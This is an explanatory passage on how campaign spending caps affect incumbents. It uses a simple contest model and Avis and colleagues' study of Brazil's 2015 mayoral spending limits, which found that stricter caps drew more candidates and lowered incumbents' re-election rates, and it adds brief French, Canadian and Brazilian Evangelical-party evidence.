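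Either result is possible in the contest model, depending on the kind of advantage the incumbent has. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a law caps each of two candidates' spending at 10. In the first row of the table, voters already know the incumbent, which is worth 10 units of free campaigning. In the second, the incumbent is no better known than the challenger but can raise money with half the effort.

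| Incumbent's advantage | Spending without a cap (incumbent, challenger) | Incumbent's votes without a cap | Incumbent's votes with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better known | 15, 25 | 50% | 67% |
| Raises money more easily | 44, 22 | 67% | 50% |

A spending cap can prevent a challenger from spending enough to become known, but it can also take away the advantage of an incumbent who spends heavily.

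Brazil's 2015 campaign finance reforms provide a test. After an investigation found that politicians had diverted public money into campaigns, the Supreme Court banned corporate donations and Congress capped spending in mayoral races. The cap was R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the most that any candidate in the municipality had spent in 2012, whichever was higher. The 70% rule therefore applied only where the top spender in 2012 had spent more than about R$142,857.

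Congress adjusted both amounts for inflation, but over different periods, so the fixed amount rose by 8% and the 70% figure by 34%. Municipalities just below the meeting point therefore had a cap of R$108,039, while those just above it had a cap of about R$133,700. Candidates in 2012 could not have foreseen the law, so municipalities on either side should otherwise have been similar, and Avis and colleagues found few differences between them.

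They found that the top spender spent about 11% less under the stricter cap than under the looser one, R$84,823 instead of R$95,036. The stricter cap also attracted about 9% more candidates, who were less wealthy on average. Total spending did not differ significantly, partly because more people ran. New competitors weaken an advertising truce between firms in the same way.

The stricter cap did not protect incumbents. Among mayors who were allowed to run again, 23% won re-election under the stricter cap and about 34% under the looser one. Incumbents spent roughly R$10,300 more under the looser cap, while all their challengers together spent only about R$1,100 more, an increase that could be due to chance. Avis and colleagues estimate that Brazilian incumbents have both kinds of advantage, in that they raise money more easily and would also win more votes than challengers if everyone spent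 the same. The fundraising advantage mattered more than the other when the cap tightened.

Voters do not seem to have lost much information. Turnout and the share of blank or invalid votes were the same under both caps, and candidates under the stricter one were more likely to campaign on Facebook. But Brazil gives candidates free television and radio time, so its cap did not reduce the number of commercials, whereas an American cap would. These figures come from the 2017 draft. The published version (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effects on candidates and re-election, but no significant short-run improvement in education or health.

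The cap restrained the big spenders, but it did not leave every player better off, because incumbents lost office as a result. Members of Congress, not the mayors, wrote the law, and they did so during a scandal. The result therefore shows how a cap affects incumbents, but not what cap they would write for themselves.

A lower cap would not have protected the mayors either. In simulations by Avis and colleagues, cutting the cap from R$100,000 to R$50,000 lowers the average incumbent's vote share by 6 points. About half of that loss comes from new candidates entering, so the effect would be smaller in a system with only two parties.

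There is less evidence from outside Brazil. Avis and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which higher spending limits were associated with fewer candidates and more spending by incumbents, consistent with the Brazilian results. Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022), in *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, studied French local elections in which larger districts had both spending limits and public repayment of campaign costs. Incumbents did worse in these districts in departmental elections, apparently because of the repayments rather than the limits. There was no such effect in municipal elections.

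Caps may favor groups that can campaign without much money. In *Special Interest Trade-offs*, Cammett, Novaes and Tuñón argue that the stricter limits in the same Brazilian reform helped Republicanos, one of the country's main Evangelical parties. Churches have members in every neighborhood and can mobilize them cheaply, so a spending limit does little to restrain that.
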